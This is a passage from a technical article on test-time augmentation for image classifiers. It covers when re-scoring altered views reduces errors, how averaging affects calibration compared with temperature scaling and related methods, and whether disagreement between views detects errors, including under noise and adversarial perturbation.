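The condition gets stricter as the classifier's accuracy rises. ResNet-18 was right on 69.4% of the ImageNet pictures, so the repair rate had to be only 2.3 times the spoil rate. The required ratio was 12 for the comment classifier, at 92.3% accuracy, and 22 for ResNet-18 on blood cells, at 95.7%. High accuracy was only part of the problem in the medical study. On tissue slides, where the required ratio was below 7, ResNet-18's accuracy fell 31.6 points from 87.0%, so re-scoring must have spoiled at least 36% of its right predictions.

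The invented classifier from the section on triggers made 600 errors on 10,000 inputs. Its trigger selected 1,500 inputs, of which 400 were wrong and 1,100 right. Suppose re-scoring these produces 120 helpful flips and 70 harmful ones. Errors fall by 50, to 550, and the error rate falls from 6.0% to 5.5%. The repair rate is 120/400, or 30%, and the spoil rate is 70/1,100, or 6.4%. The repair rate is therefore 4.7 times the spoil rate, above the 1,100/400 = 2.75 that the condition requires.

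Of the 8,500 inputs that did not fire the trigger, 8,300 were classified correctly and 200 incorrectly. Re-scoring them would reduce errors only if the repair rate were more than 41.5 times the spoil rate. If re-scoring spoiled just 1% of the correct predictions, or 83, it would have to repair 83 of the 200 wrong ones to break even. This is the best argument for a trigger. Besides saving computation, a trigger avoids re-scoring inputs where almost any change of answer would be for the worse.

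But confident predictions are also harder to overturn. Averaging a 0.99 prediction with three altered views changes the predicted class only if those views disagree strongly, so the spoil rate among confident inputs may be very low. Some classifiers are also often wrong even when they are confident. BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar sentiment texts was 52%, so the repair rate across the whole set needed to be only 1.1 times the spoil rate for re-scoring to raise accuracy. This helps to explain why re-scoring everything beat the trigger there.

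The same calculation can guide the choice of threshold. The lower threshold considered earlier for the invented classifier added 14 correct predictions for each additional error, so it reduces the error rate only if the repair rate among the added inputs is more than 14 times the spoil rate. With a spoil rate of 2%, the repair rate would have to exceed 28%. A designer with enough labelled examples can lower the threshold one step at a time and stop when the newly added inputs no longer meet the condition.

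The error rate counts all errors equally. If the average harmful flip does twice as much damage as the average helpful flip prevents, the 70 harmful flips outweigh the 120 helpful ones, and re-scoring does net harm despite lowering the error rate. With speed-limit signs, this could happen if the harmful flips mostly changed correctly read 30s to 80s, while the helpful ones mostly corrected 50s misread as 30s.

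## The effect on calibration

Averaging changes the confidence of a prediction, whether or not it changes the predicted class. Across the four views of the road sign, the top class had a probability of 0.50, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.50, or 0.56 on average. The top class in the combined prediction had a probability of only 0.51, because the top class was 30 in the original view but 50 in the altered ones.

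The limit that holds for entropy has a counterpart for confidence, since a combined prediction can never be more confident than the views are on average:

maxₖ p̄ₖ ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ maxₖ pᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the probability that view i gives to class k, and maxₖ takes the largest value over the classes. The rule holds because each view gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the top class of the average. The two sides are equal if all views have the same top class. If their top classes differ, the combined confidence is lower, except in some ties.

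An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if the networks are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must be underconfident. This is because each calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the ensemble's average confidence is no higher than the average across its members. The same reasoning applies to averaging predictions over several views of one input, although the altered views may be less accurate than the original and poorly calibrated even before averaging.

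Whether lower confidence improves calibration depends on how overconfident the classifier was beforehand. Suppose averaging lowers mean confidence by 6 points and raises accuracy by 1. A classifier with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy ends up at 84% and 81%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. If both started at 80%, they end up at 74% and 81%, which creates a gap of 7 points. The MedMNIST results fit this pattern, since ECE fell for a badly calibrated classifier and rose for a well calibrated one, though the well calibrated one also lost a lot of accuracy.

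Some image classifiers are underconfident before any averaging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which are newer than the classifiers in most calibration research. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. The study didn't test augmentation, but averaging would probably make ConvNeXt's calibration worse. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that training on Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, also makes networks less confident, and that averaging several such networks adds to the underconfidence.

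On triggered inputs, the combined prediction may still be more confident than the original, because the trigger selects inputs whose first predictions were unusually uncertain. The trigger also leaves the most confident predictions unchanged, including the errors that contribute most to overconfidence. The calibration studies described below re-scored every input, so a system with a trigger may improve calibration less than they report.

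### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the obvious alternative, because it needs no extra passes. With zₖ as the logit for class k, the scaled probabilities are

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. At T = 2, the daylight photograph's probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 become 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11. At T = 0.5, the first rises above 0.99.

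T is usually chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the held-out data, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. An example where p was 0.90 adds 0.11 to the total, while one where p was 0.01 adds 4.61. An overconfident classifier gives the correct class a very low probability on several examples, and a T above 1 reduces the loss on them. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021.

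A designer who can't see the logits can raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives exactly the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T, so temperature scaling works on any system that returns a full set of probabilities.

The main weakness of temperature scaling is that it uses the same temperature for every input. Wu and Gales point out that this makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident, even if some need the opposite correction. Temperature scaling also can't distinguish between two inputs with the same probabilities. If a blurred sign and a sharp one both get 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they still have identical scores after scaling. Altered views could separate them if the predictions change for the blurred sign but not for the sharp one.

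Comparing Brier scores as well as ECE helps show whether augmentation adds information about which answers are right. ECE measures only calibration, whereas the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If two methods give the same answers and have similar ECE, the one with the lower Brier score probably separates them better.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

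Conde and Premebida (2022), in *Adaptive-TTA*, introduced an early version of the method mentioned in the first section, which adjusts confidence but keeps the predicted class. It combines the altered views into one prediction q, with a learned weight for each type of change, and mixes q with the original prediction p⁰:

p = (1 − ω) p⁰ + ω q

The mixing weight ω starts at a learned upper limit. If the mixture's top class differs from the original prediction, the system lowers ω in steps of 0.01 until the original class ranks first again.

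For the dusk photograph, the three altered copies have average probabilities of 0.30, 0.58 and 0.12 for 30, 50 and 80. With ω at its upper limit of 0.60, the first mixture gives 0.38 to 30 and 0.47 to 50, which changes the top class. The system lowers ω to 0.41, where 30 leads by 0.418 to 0.415. It still answers 30, but its confidence drops from 0.50 to 0.42. This prevents a harmful flip but makes a right answer less confident if the sign reads 30, whereas if it reads 50, the method misses a helpful flip but at least makes the wrong answer less confident.

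Conde and Premebida chose the weights that gave the lowest ECE on labelled pictures, which is a risky target because a useless classifier can also have a low ECE. In the 2023 follow-up, Conde and colleagues minimised the negative log-likelihood instead. They tested two versions, V-ATTA, which has one weight per type of change, and M-ATTA, which has a separate weight for each type and class. The changes were mirror images, crops, brightness and contrast. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and every method learned its settings from the same 1,000 labelled pictures. AID is a collection of aerial photographs:

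| Pictures | Measure | No calibration | Temperature scaling | V-ATTA | M-ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-100 | Brier score | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| AID | ECE | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| AID | Brier score | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

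On the two CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement in ECE without any extra passes. V-ATTA's Brier score was still 7% to 8% lower there, and 44% lower on the aerial photographs. None of these methods changes the predicted class, so the altered views probably helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

M-ATTA shows the risk of learning too many weights. On CIFAR-100 it learned hundreds of weights from 1,000 images. Its Brier score was 0.107 on those images but 0.135 on new ones, whereas V-ATTA's barely changed (0.124 and 0.127).

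### Simulated black boxes in radiology

Hospitals often can't inspect or retrain the commercial systems they use. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (September 2026), Le, Paschali and colleagues tested whether re-scoring could improve the calibration of such a system without access to its internals. They trained their own networks on CT scans and then used only the output probabilities. One task was to detect bleeding inside the skull (4,354 test scans), and the other was to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (3,676 test scans). They trained three networks for each task and averaged the results.

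The researchers made 18 altered copies of each scan by applying six kinds of change (scaling, rotation, shearing, motion blur, noise and undersampling, which imitates a scan with less data) at three strengths. A radiologist reviewed the strengths for plausibility. The researchers' own method, DualTTA, learns a weight for each copy and mixes the weighted result with the original prediction, as V-ATTA does. Unlike V-ATTA, it can change the answer if the copies' combined prediction has a confidence more than 0.10 above the original's.

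| Method | Embolism, ECE | Embolism, Brier score | Bleeding, ECE | Bleeding, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Highest probability from any view | 0.336 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

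Plain averaging improved ECE for the badly calibrated embolism networks and slightly worsened it for the bleeding networks, as expected from the argument about confidence. But ECE varied by about 0.02 among the three bleeding networks, so the rise from 0.051 to 0.058 may be chance. DualTTA's advantage over temperature scaling on that task (0.029 against 0.032) may also be chance, and a hospital would have to score every scan 19 times to get it.

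On embolism, DualTTA more than halved the ECE, while temperature scaling had no effect. One possible reason is that the networks gave nearly all patients too high a risk. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling moves probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, so it can't lower them all. Platt scaling, an older method, also fits a number that shifts all the log-odds up or down, so it could correct such an error. It would have been a useful comparison, but Le and colleagues didn't include it.

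The embolism networks were also poor at separating patients with and without an embolism. Their AUROC was 0.651, and re-scoring didn't improve it. About 24% of the patients had an embolism. A program that ignored the scan and gave everyone a 24% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, slightly better than DualTTA's 0.185. The large improvement on embolism therefore made the probabilities less misleading, but not useful for deciding which patients to treat.

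A hospital that receives probabilities from a black box can apply temperature scaling with the power formula above, although Le and colleagues describe the method as unavailable for black boxes. They acknowledge testing no commercial systems and no scans from other hospitals or scanners.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

A designer can apply temperature scaling to re-scored predictions. In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), Hekler, Brinker and Buettner fitted the temperature on unaltered images. For each new image, they averaged the logits of the original and four altered copies, then applied the temperature to that average. They tested nine networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of skin lesions.

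Adding the altered copies to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.006 to 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.026 to 0.023 on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 0.027 to 0.033 on skin lesions. It also raised the ECE on skin lesions for three other calibration methods. The networks differed from one another by more than these amounts, so the rise isn't firm evidence of harm. The Brier score fell on all three datasets, and accuracy on skin lesions rose from 85.1% to 86.9%.

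The rise in ECE may come from fitting the temperature to single-pass scores and applying it to averaged ones. Averaged logits tend to be less extreme, so a temperature that corrects single-pass scores can make averages underconfident. The remedy is to re-score the labelled examples too and fit the temperature to their averages. Wu and Gales recommend this for ensembles, where they found that calibrating each member separately did not calibrate the average. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) likewise treats the order of averaging and scaling as an important choice.

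*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that temperature scaling before averaging may change the predicted class, while scaling afterwards preserves it. Suppose three views give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.35. Their average is 0.53, so the classifier predicts the first class. Scaling each view at T = 0.5 before averaging changes the probabilities to 0.99, 0.22 and 0.22. Their average is 0.48, so the classifier predicts the second class.

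### Models that return only a label

Some services return a class name without any probabilities, so there is no entropy for a trigger to use and no logits or probabilities for temperature scaling. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, estimated confidence from the share s of altered copies that keep the original label:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−a Φ⁻¹(s)))

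Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It is 0 when half the copies keep the label, about 1 when 84% do and about 2 when 98% do. With a = 1, the confidences are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The designer fits the parameter a on labelled pictures. The formula assumes that the changes shift the network's internal score by normally distributed amounts, so that the share of copies that keep the label indicates how far the picture is from the boundary between two classes.

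The baseline gives every label a confidence of 100%, so its ECE equals its error rate. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, that was 0.316, and ten rotated copies reduced it to 0.047. Almost any sensible baseline would do the same. For example, a designer could measure the accuracy, 68.4%, on the labelled pictures that Pitas and Arbel used to fit a, and assign that confidence to every prediction. The ECE would then be close to zero, and the Brier score, which in this study sums over all classes, would be about 0.53, the same as with the rotated copies.

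The AUROC of 0.778 is the better evidence. Any constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, so the rotated copies helped rank answers by reliability. The Brier score didn't improve more because accuracy fell to 65.9%. This loss is odd, since the formula assigns a confidence to the original label and shouldn't change the label itself. Perhaps the tests returned the most common label among the copies instead. A system that kept the original label might get the better ranking without losing accuracy.

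The results on ImageNet were weak with only two altered copies per picture. Rotations lowered the ECE of EfficientNet, another image classifier, from 0.158 to 0.144, but its accuracy fell by 1.5 points and its Brier score rose from 0.316 to 0.320.

### Separate calibration for triggered inputs

An entropy trigger creates a problem that didn't arise in these studies. Inputs below the threshold keep the confidence from a single pass, while triggered inputs get a confidence from an average over augmented copies. The same confidence can therefore correspond to different accuracy in the two groups.

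After re-scoring, the invented classifier was right on 1,150 of its 1,500 triggered inputs, or 76.7%. Suppose its mean confidence was 62% on those inputs, making it underconfident by 14.7 points, and its confidence matched its accuracy on the other 8,500. The triggered inputs are 15% of the total, so their gap adds 0.15 × 14.7 = 2.2 points to an average over all 10,000. The resulting ECE of 0.022 is low, about what V-ATTA achieved on the aerial photographs, even though the error is large on the inputs where reliable confidence matters most.

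Pooling both groups in the same ECE bins can hide the gap completely. For example, a bin might hold 100 single scores and 100 averaged scores, all at 0.80. If 75 of the predictions with single scores and 85 of those with averaged scores are correct, the groups are off by 5 points in opposite directions. Their combined accuracy is 0.80, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

The solution is to calibrate the groups separately. The designer runs the finished procedure on labelled examples, divides them by whether the trigger fired, and fits one temperature to the single scores and another to the averaged scores. If all the averaged predictions in the example were 0.62 against 0.38, a temperature of 0.41 would raise the 0.62 to 0.767. Wu and Gales tested a similar idea on ensembles, using different temperatures for predictions in different regions, and report that this was effective with few extra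 parameters to fit. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) combines augmentation with prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes. These sets also need to be checked separately for each group.

The trigger should keep using the unscaled probabilities unless the designer resets its threshold. At T = 2, the daylight photograph's entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.72, just above the threshold of 0.70, so the trigger would fire even though the classifier's unscaled confidence was 95%.

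Separate calibration requires more labelled data. If the trigger fires on 15% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 150 triggered ones. An accuracy near 77% measured on 150 examples is typically off by about 3.5 points. Fitting a single temperature to those 150 is still reasonable. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner found that temperature scaling worked almost as well on small samples as on large ones, whereas isotonic regression, which fits a flexible step function, got substantially worse as the sample shrank. A designer can also label extra triggered inputs, because each temperature is fitted to only one group.

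### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Both temperature scaling and learned weights rely on labelled examples that resemble the inputs the system will meet. Conde and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier tests and applied them to two sets of unfamiliar pictures. One consisted of CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise and blur, the other of aerial photographs from a different collection:

| Pictures | Measure | No calibration | Temperature scaling | V-ATTA |
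|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise and blur | ECE | 0.313 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise and blur | Brier score | 0.308 | 0.245 | 0.226 |
| Other aerial photographs | ECE | 0.306 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Other aerial photographs | Brier score | 0.317 | 0.262 | 0.252 |

V-ATTA beat temperature scaling in both cases, but neither came close to good calibration. On CIFAR-10, V-ATTA's ECE was nearly 16 times as high as on ordinary pictures. Conde and colleagues also showed aerial photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 pictures to the aerial classifier, to see whether entropy would rise on unsuitable inputs. V-ATTA and temperature scaling had similar effects on entropy, and isotonic regression raised it most.

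Hekler, Brinker and Buettner took networks trained on skin lesion photographs from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland and tested them on photographs from New York and Sydney. Adding altered copies of each test photograph improved the Brier score in both places. For one network, they also measured how often its most confident predictions were right on the 830 New York photographs. With temperature scaling alone, 540 predictions met a confidence threshold of 0.80, and 75.2% of them were right. With altered copies as well, 540 predictions again met the threshold, and 78.7% were right. Above 0.95, 85.7% of the 119 predictions made with altered copies were right, so even the corrected confidence was about 10 points too high. The uncalibrated network made 666 predictions above 0.95, and 74.3% of them were right. Calling every lesion benign would have been about as accurate, since 74% of the lesions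 were benign.

These results come from older kinds of network, which become more overconfident as the data get less familiar, so lowering their confidence helps. Networks that start out underconfident can respond differently. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, the ECE of the newer networks fell as damage to the pictures got worse, because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence. Temperature scaling, which raised their confidence to suit ordinary pictures, made calibration worse on badly damaged ones. It increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of damage. Averaging altered views might counteract this by lowering confidence again, but nobody in these studies tested that combination.

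Unfamiliar data also change the proportion of inputs that fire the trigger. If November fog raises the firing rate from 15% to 40% and the gap among triggered inputs stays at 14.7 points, that gap adds 5.9 points to the overall average instead of 2.2. Overall calibration gets worse even though it hasn't worsened within either group. If the gap changes too, the old temperatures no longer fit, and the designer needs newly labelled examples from both groups to set new ones.

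## Whether disagreement between views finds errors that entropy misses

An average of several views doesn't show how much the views differed. Some researchers use that difference as a warning sign. An answer that changes when a photograph gets slightly brighter seems more likely to be wrong than one that stays the same under every mild change. For a system that already computes entropy, though, disagreement helps only if it reveals something that entropy did not.

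Disagreement between views can be associated with errors even when it adds no information beyond entropy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions have high entropy and 30% of these are wrong, while only 5% of the other 800 are wrong. Mild changes to the inputs flip 100 of the high-entropy predictions and 20 of the rest. If flips are unrelated to errors within each group, 31 of the 120 flipped predictions are wrong (26%), compared with 69 of the 880 stable ones (8%). Flipped predictions are wrong about three times as often because most of them have high entropy, so someone who already knows which group a prediction is in learns nothing more about its risk of error from whether it flipped.

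### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh tested whether disagreement adds information in this stricter sense. Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six altered copies of each picture: one rotated by 2 degrees, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG file. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation is the average size of the change in the top class's probability. The consistency score combines the two:

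consistency = ½ × stability + ½ × (1 − deviation)

The classifier's label for the dusk photograph of the road sign changed from 30 to 50 in all three altered copies, so the photograph's stability is 0. The top probability was 0.50 for the original and 0.60, 0.64 and 0.50 for the copies, so the deviation is 0.08 and the consistency score is 0.46. The cropped copy adds nothing to the deviation, even though its label changed, because its top class has the same probability as the original's. The researchers tried three other definitions of deviation, two of which detect this kind of label change, but the results hardly improved.

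The experiments used four datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes), a set of scenery images in six classes, and OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans in four classes. Each evaluation covered 1,000 images.

The six changes differed greatly in how often they flipped predictions. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of the predictions of one group of networks, and brightening flipped only 2.8%, even though it altered the pixels about twice as much. On the retinal scans, noise flipped 21.9% and JPEG compression 2.3%, while the rotation was too small to alter the pictures. Label stability counts every flip equally, so on CIFAR-10 it gives a common flip after JPEG compression the same weight as a rare one after brightening.

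To check whether the changes preserved the labels, Kalita and Singh showed a vision-language model 360 altered and 60 unaltered pictures without telling it the original class. The model gave the original class for all 420. This is reassuring for ordinary photographs, but no people judged the pictures, and the check left out the retinal scans. It also didn't single out doubtful pictures, whose correct label is the easiest to change.

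### Why a flip requires a small margin

The study includes a short proof relating flips to the logit margin. Let zₖ be the logit of the predicted class k before the change, and let γ be the margin, which is zₖ minus the next-highest logit. The change adds Δₖ to zₖ and Δⱼ to the logit of another class j.

Before the change, class j was behind by at least γ. If the prediction flips to class j, that class must have made up the whole gap:

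Δⱼ − Δₖ ≥ γ

The difference between two numbers is never more than √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. Including the changes in the other logits can only increase that sum, so

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖, the displacement, is the square root of the sum of all the squared logit changes. The dusk photograph has a margin of 0.51, so a displacement of 0.36 is enough to flip it if one logit falls by 0.255 and the other rises by the same amount. The daylight photograph has a margin of 3.46 and needs a displacement of at least 2.45. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier or the change.

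Whether a prediction flips thus depends on its original logits and on how the change moves them. A single pass already provides the original logits, so counting flips can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move differently. Kalita and Singh prove that if the movement is statistically independent of correctness given the original logits, no score that uses stability and deviation can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from those logits alone. This follows because stability and deviation are computed from the logits and their movement.

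In 84 runs, they then sorted the pictures into ten groups by margin and checked within each group whether wrong predictions had larger displacements than right ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and only 37 runs exceeded 0.5. Label stability reached an AUROC of 0.535 within the groups. Adding displacement and stability to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

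The displacement measures how far the logits moved but not in which direction. It can therefore be larger when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, than when a move towards the runner-up flips the prediction. Label stability does depend on direction, but it did only slightly better.

### Results on undamaged pictures

The full comparison consisted of 201 evaluations. "Frozen" networks keep the weights they acquired on ImageNet, and only a new final layer learns the dataset. The mixed networks are 13 frozen architectures tested on CIFAR-10. Each ensemble has five final layers on top of one shared network. All figures are AUROCs for separating right predictions from wrong ones:

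| Networks | Evaluations | Maximum softmax probability | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Maximum softmax probability did better than the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, it led by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Entropy scored 0.870 on the same networks, 0.051 above the consistency score. The consistency score takes seven passes per picture, and on the researchers' hardware it took 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

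Entropy misses errors made with high confidence, so the most relevant result is for predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. Each run had about 600 of these, including 15 errors. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.508 on them, which is no better than guessing. The consistency score reached 0.692, but the margin, which requires no extra computation, reached 0.773. Presumably most confident predictions keep the same label under all six changes, so they tie for the highest stability whether they are right or wrong. The margin can still distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one.

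One score based on several views did beat maximum softmax probability. Averaging the confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. On the mixed networks, averaging made no difference (0.865 for both), and the share of copies that agreed on a label scored only 0.742.

Kalita and Singh explain that averaging can improve the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas agreement only adds a noisier measure of the same thing. That explanation is incomplete because their proof also applies to averages, which depend only on the original logits and how they move across views. The gain must therefore arise because maximum softmax probability does not make the best use of the original logits, or because mirroring and shifting move right and wrong predictions differently. The test within margin groups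 can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since it covered only the six other changes and only frozen networks.

### Certifying that a prediction won't flip

A designer can also use the inequality to identify stable predictions without making altered copies of each new input. The designer first applies the six changes to, say, 1,000 unlabelled pictures and records √2 times the largest displacement for each. For a permitted risk of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. A new input gets what Kalita and Singh call a no-flip certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold.

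A certified input can flip only if √2 times its largest displacement exceeds the threshold. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 1,000, this value is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the chance that it ranks above the 951st is at most 50 in 1,001, just under 5%. The designer needs no labels, because displacements depend only on logits.

At this setting the rule certified 23.2% of pictures across 84 runs, and no run exceeded the permitted risk. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. But the guarantee limits only the chance that an input is certified and its prediction flips, so it is weak when few inputs are certified. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of pictures, so that chance would have been below 5% even if every certified prediction had flipped. The observed flip rate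 of about one in 1,000 certified predictions is better evidence.

If no view changes the label, neither a vote nor an average of probabilities can change it, so a system could skip re-scoring for certified inputs. This would save little computation, because an entropy trigger already skips most predictions with large margins. The certificate also doesn't show whether the label is right.

On the retinal scans, many predicted labels were stable but wrong. The frozen convolutional networks were right on about 63% of scans, but their consistency scores averaged about 0.94. Much of the problem came from the training data, where 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit in the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Correcting the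 scores for the class proportions raised the average recognition rate for drusen from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency.

The researchers reproduced this effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training pictures of birds and cats. The network then correctly classified only 9% of the birds and cats in the test, but 82% of the altered copies kept their original label. A classifier trained on few examples of a class can misclassify it in every view, in which case counting disagreements will not reveal the mistake.

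### Noise that raises confidence

Disagreement was more useful where the original scores were misleading. Kalita and Singh took the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all the corruptions together, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828 and entropy had 0.837. On the four kinds of noise, however, the consistency score beat the margin score by 0.05 to 0.11. Confidence was also most inflated on noise, where it exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points.

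The blurred copy was the most useful of the six. A score based on it alone reached 0.878 on noisy pictures, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it is likely to change a prediction that depended on the noise but not one that depended on the object. Right and wrong predictions with the same logits then respond differently to blurring, which the proof requires for disagreement to add information.

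To use this, a designer has to know that the damage is noise. On blurred pictures the consistency score did about 0.04 worse than the margin. The researchers also trained a statistical model to combine consistency with confidence. The AUROC rose by 0.13 when the model's labelled examples had the same noise as the test pictures, by 0.067 when they had other kinds of noise, and by only 0.002 when they had blur, weather and other damage. Making all six changes stronger didn't help either. On undamaged pictures, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the original strength to 0.755 at the highest.

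### Confident errors made by attackers

An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, while the classifier becomes confident of a wrong class. Kalita and Singh applied a standard attack of this kind, which made no allowance for their check, and measured how well several scores separated attacked pictures from untouched ones. The columns give the most that the attack could change any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255:

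| Score | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the network's internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked pictures usually had higher confidence than the untouched ones. Reversing the score would detect the attack almost perfectly at the largest budget, but in ordinary use it would flag the most reliable predictions. The consistency score doesn't have this problem, and it beat maximum softmax probability in all 42 runs at every budget. The researchers had written down this prediction before running the experiment, so they can't have picked it from many results afterwards. The movement of the network's internal features under the same six changes was an even better signal, but measuring it requires access to those features.

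An attacker who allows for the check can evade it, but at the cost of most of the attack's success.

An entropy trigger can prevent a system from using this signal. Suppose an attack leaves the photograph of the road sign with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.70, so the system answers without making the copies that would have disagreed. Noise can cause the same problem, since it also produces confident errors.

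To catch such cases, the system would have to score at least one altered copy of every input. For the invented classifier, which scores 8 altered views of each input that fires its trigger (15% of inputs), this would raise the average from 2.2 passes per input to about 3. Re-scoring only uncertain inputs saves compute by trusting confident predictions, and attackers exploit that trust.

### Studies with more favourable results

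Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, found clear gains from averaged confidence. They kept the classifier's original label and scored it by averaging that label's probability over the original and altered views. For the dusk photograph, the label is 30 and the score is 0.35. The score reflects both confidence and disagreement, because it is low if the classifier was unsure about the original view or if the altered views favour another class.

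They compared it with the maximum softmax probability of a single pass, using a measure whose values match AUROC in their tables. The measure rose from 0.930 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10, from 0.868 to 0.881 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.862 to 0.873 for the most accurate network on ImageNet. It rose even for an ensemble of five separately trained networks, from 0.922 to 0.932 on STL-10. These gains are about as large as the one Kalita and Singh found for averaged confidence. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Averaging over views can help a little, but counting label changes is a poor substitute for confidence.

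The gain was far larger on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.839. Someone accepting 1% errors could have kept 56% of the predictions instead of 17%. However, the single-pass baseline was unusually weak there, and Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not test whether entropy or the margin, which require no extra passes, would have done better.

The SVHN views were also unusual because many of them shifted the image by 8 to 14 pixels out of 32, which can push part of a digit out of the frame. When the researchers used these views to choose the label as well, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.6%. Views that help to judge an answer can therefore make the choice of answer worse, and a system could use different views for the two tasks. Finding suitable views requires labelled data. The researchers chose a separate set for each dataset using a small labelled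 sample, which they kept out of the final test.

Tests of single changes show why the choice of change matters. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's confidence on mirrored pictures separated right predictions from wrong ones almost as well as its confidence on the originals (0.853 against 0.858). On house numbers, confidence on mirrored pictures scored 0.386, worse than guessing, because most digits are no longer digits when mirrored.

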